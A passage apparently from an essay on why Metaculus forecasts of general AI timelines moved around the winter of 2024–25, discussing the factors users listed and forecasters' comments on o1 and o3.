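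Other news could also have moved the forecasts. Metaculus lets users list factors that would move the general AI date, and the leading ones in February 2026 included a war over Taiwan, strict regulation, a collapse in funding, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and agents that can reliably complete more than 50 steps. These are guesses about the future, so they don't explain what happened a year earlier, but some, such as funding and regulation, were also in the news in the winter of 2024–25.

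Kokotajlo's comment shows that at least one serious forecaster believed in the slowdown but kept his date because other evidence offset it. Greenblatt's shows that o1 and o3 led someone to move their date earlier for the reason OpenAI had offered. These comments don't show how common either reaction was. The large group of people who made their first Metaculus forecast after o3 may have moved the median more than anyone, but no collection of comments could show how common these reactions were among them, because they had no earlier date on the site to change.
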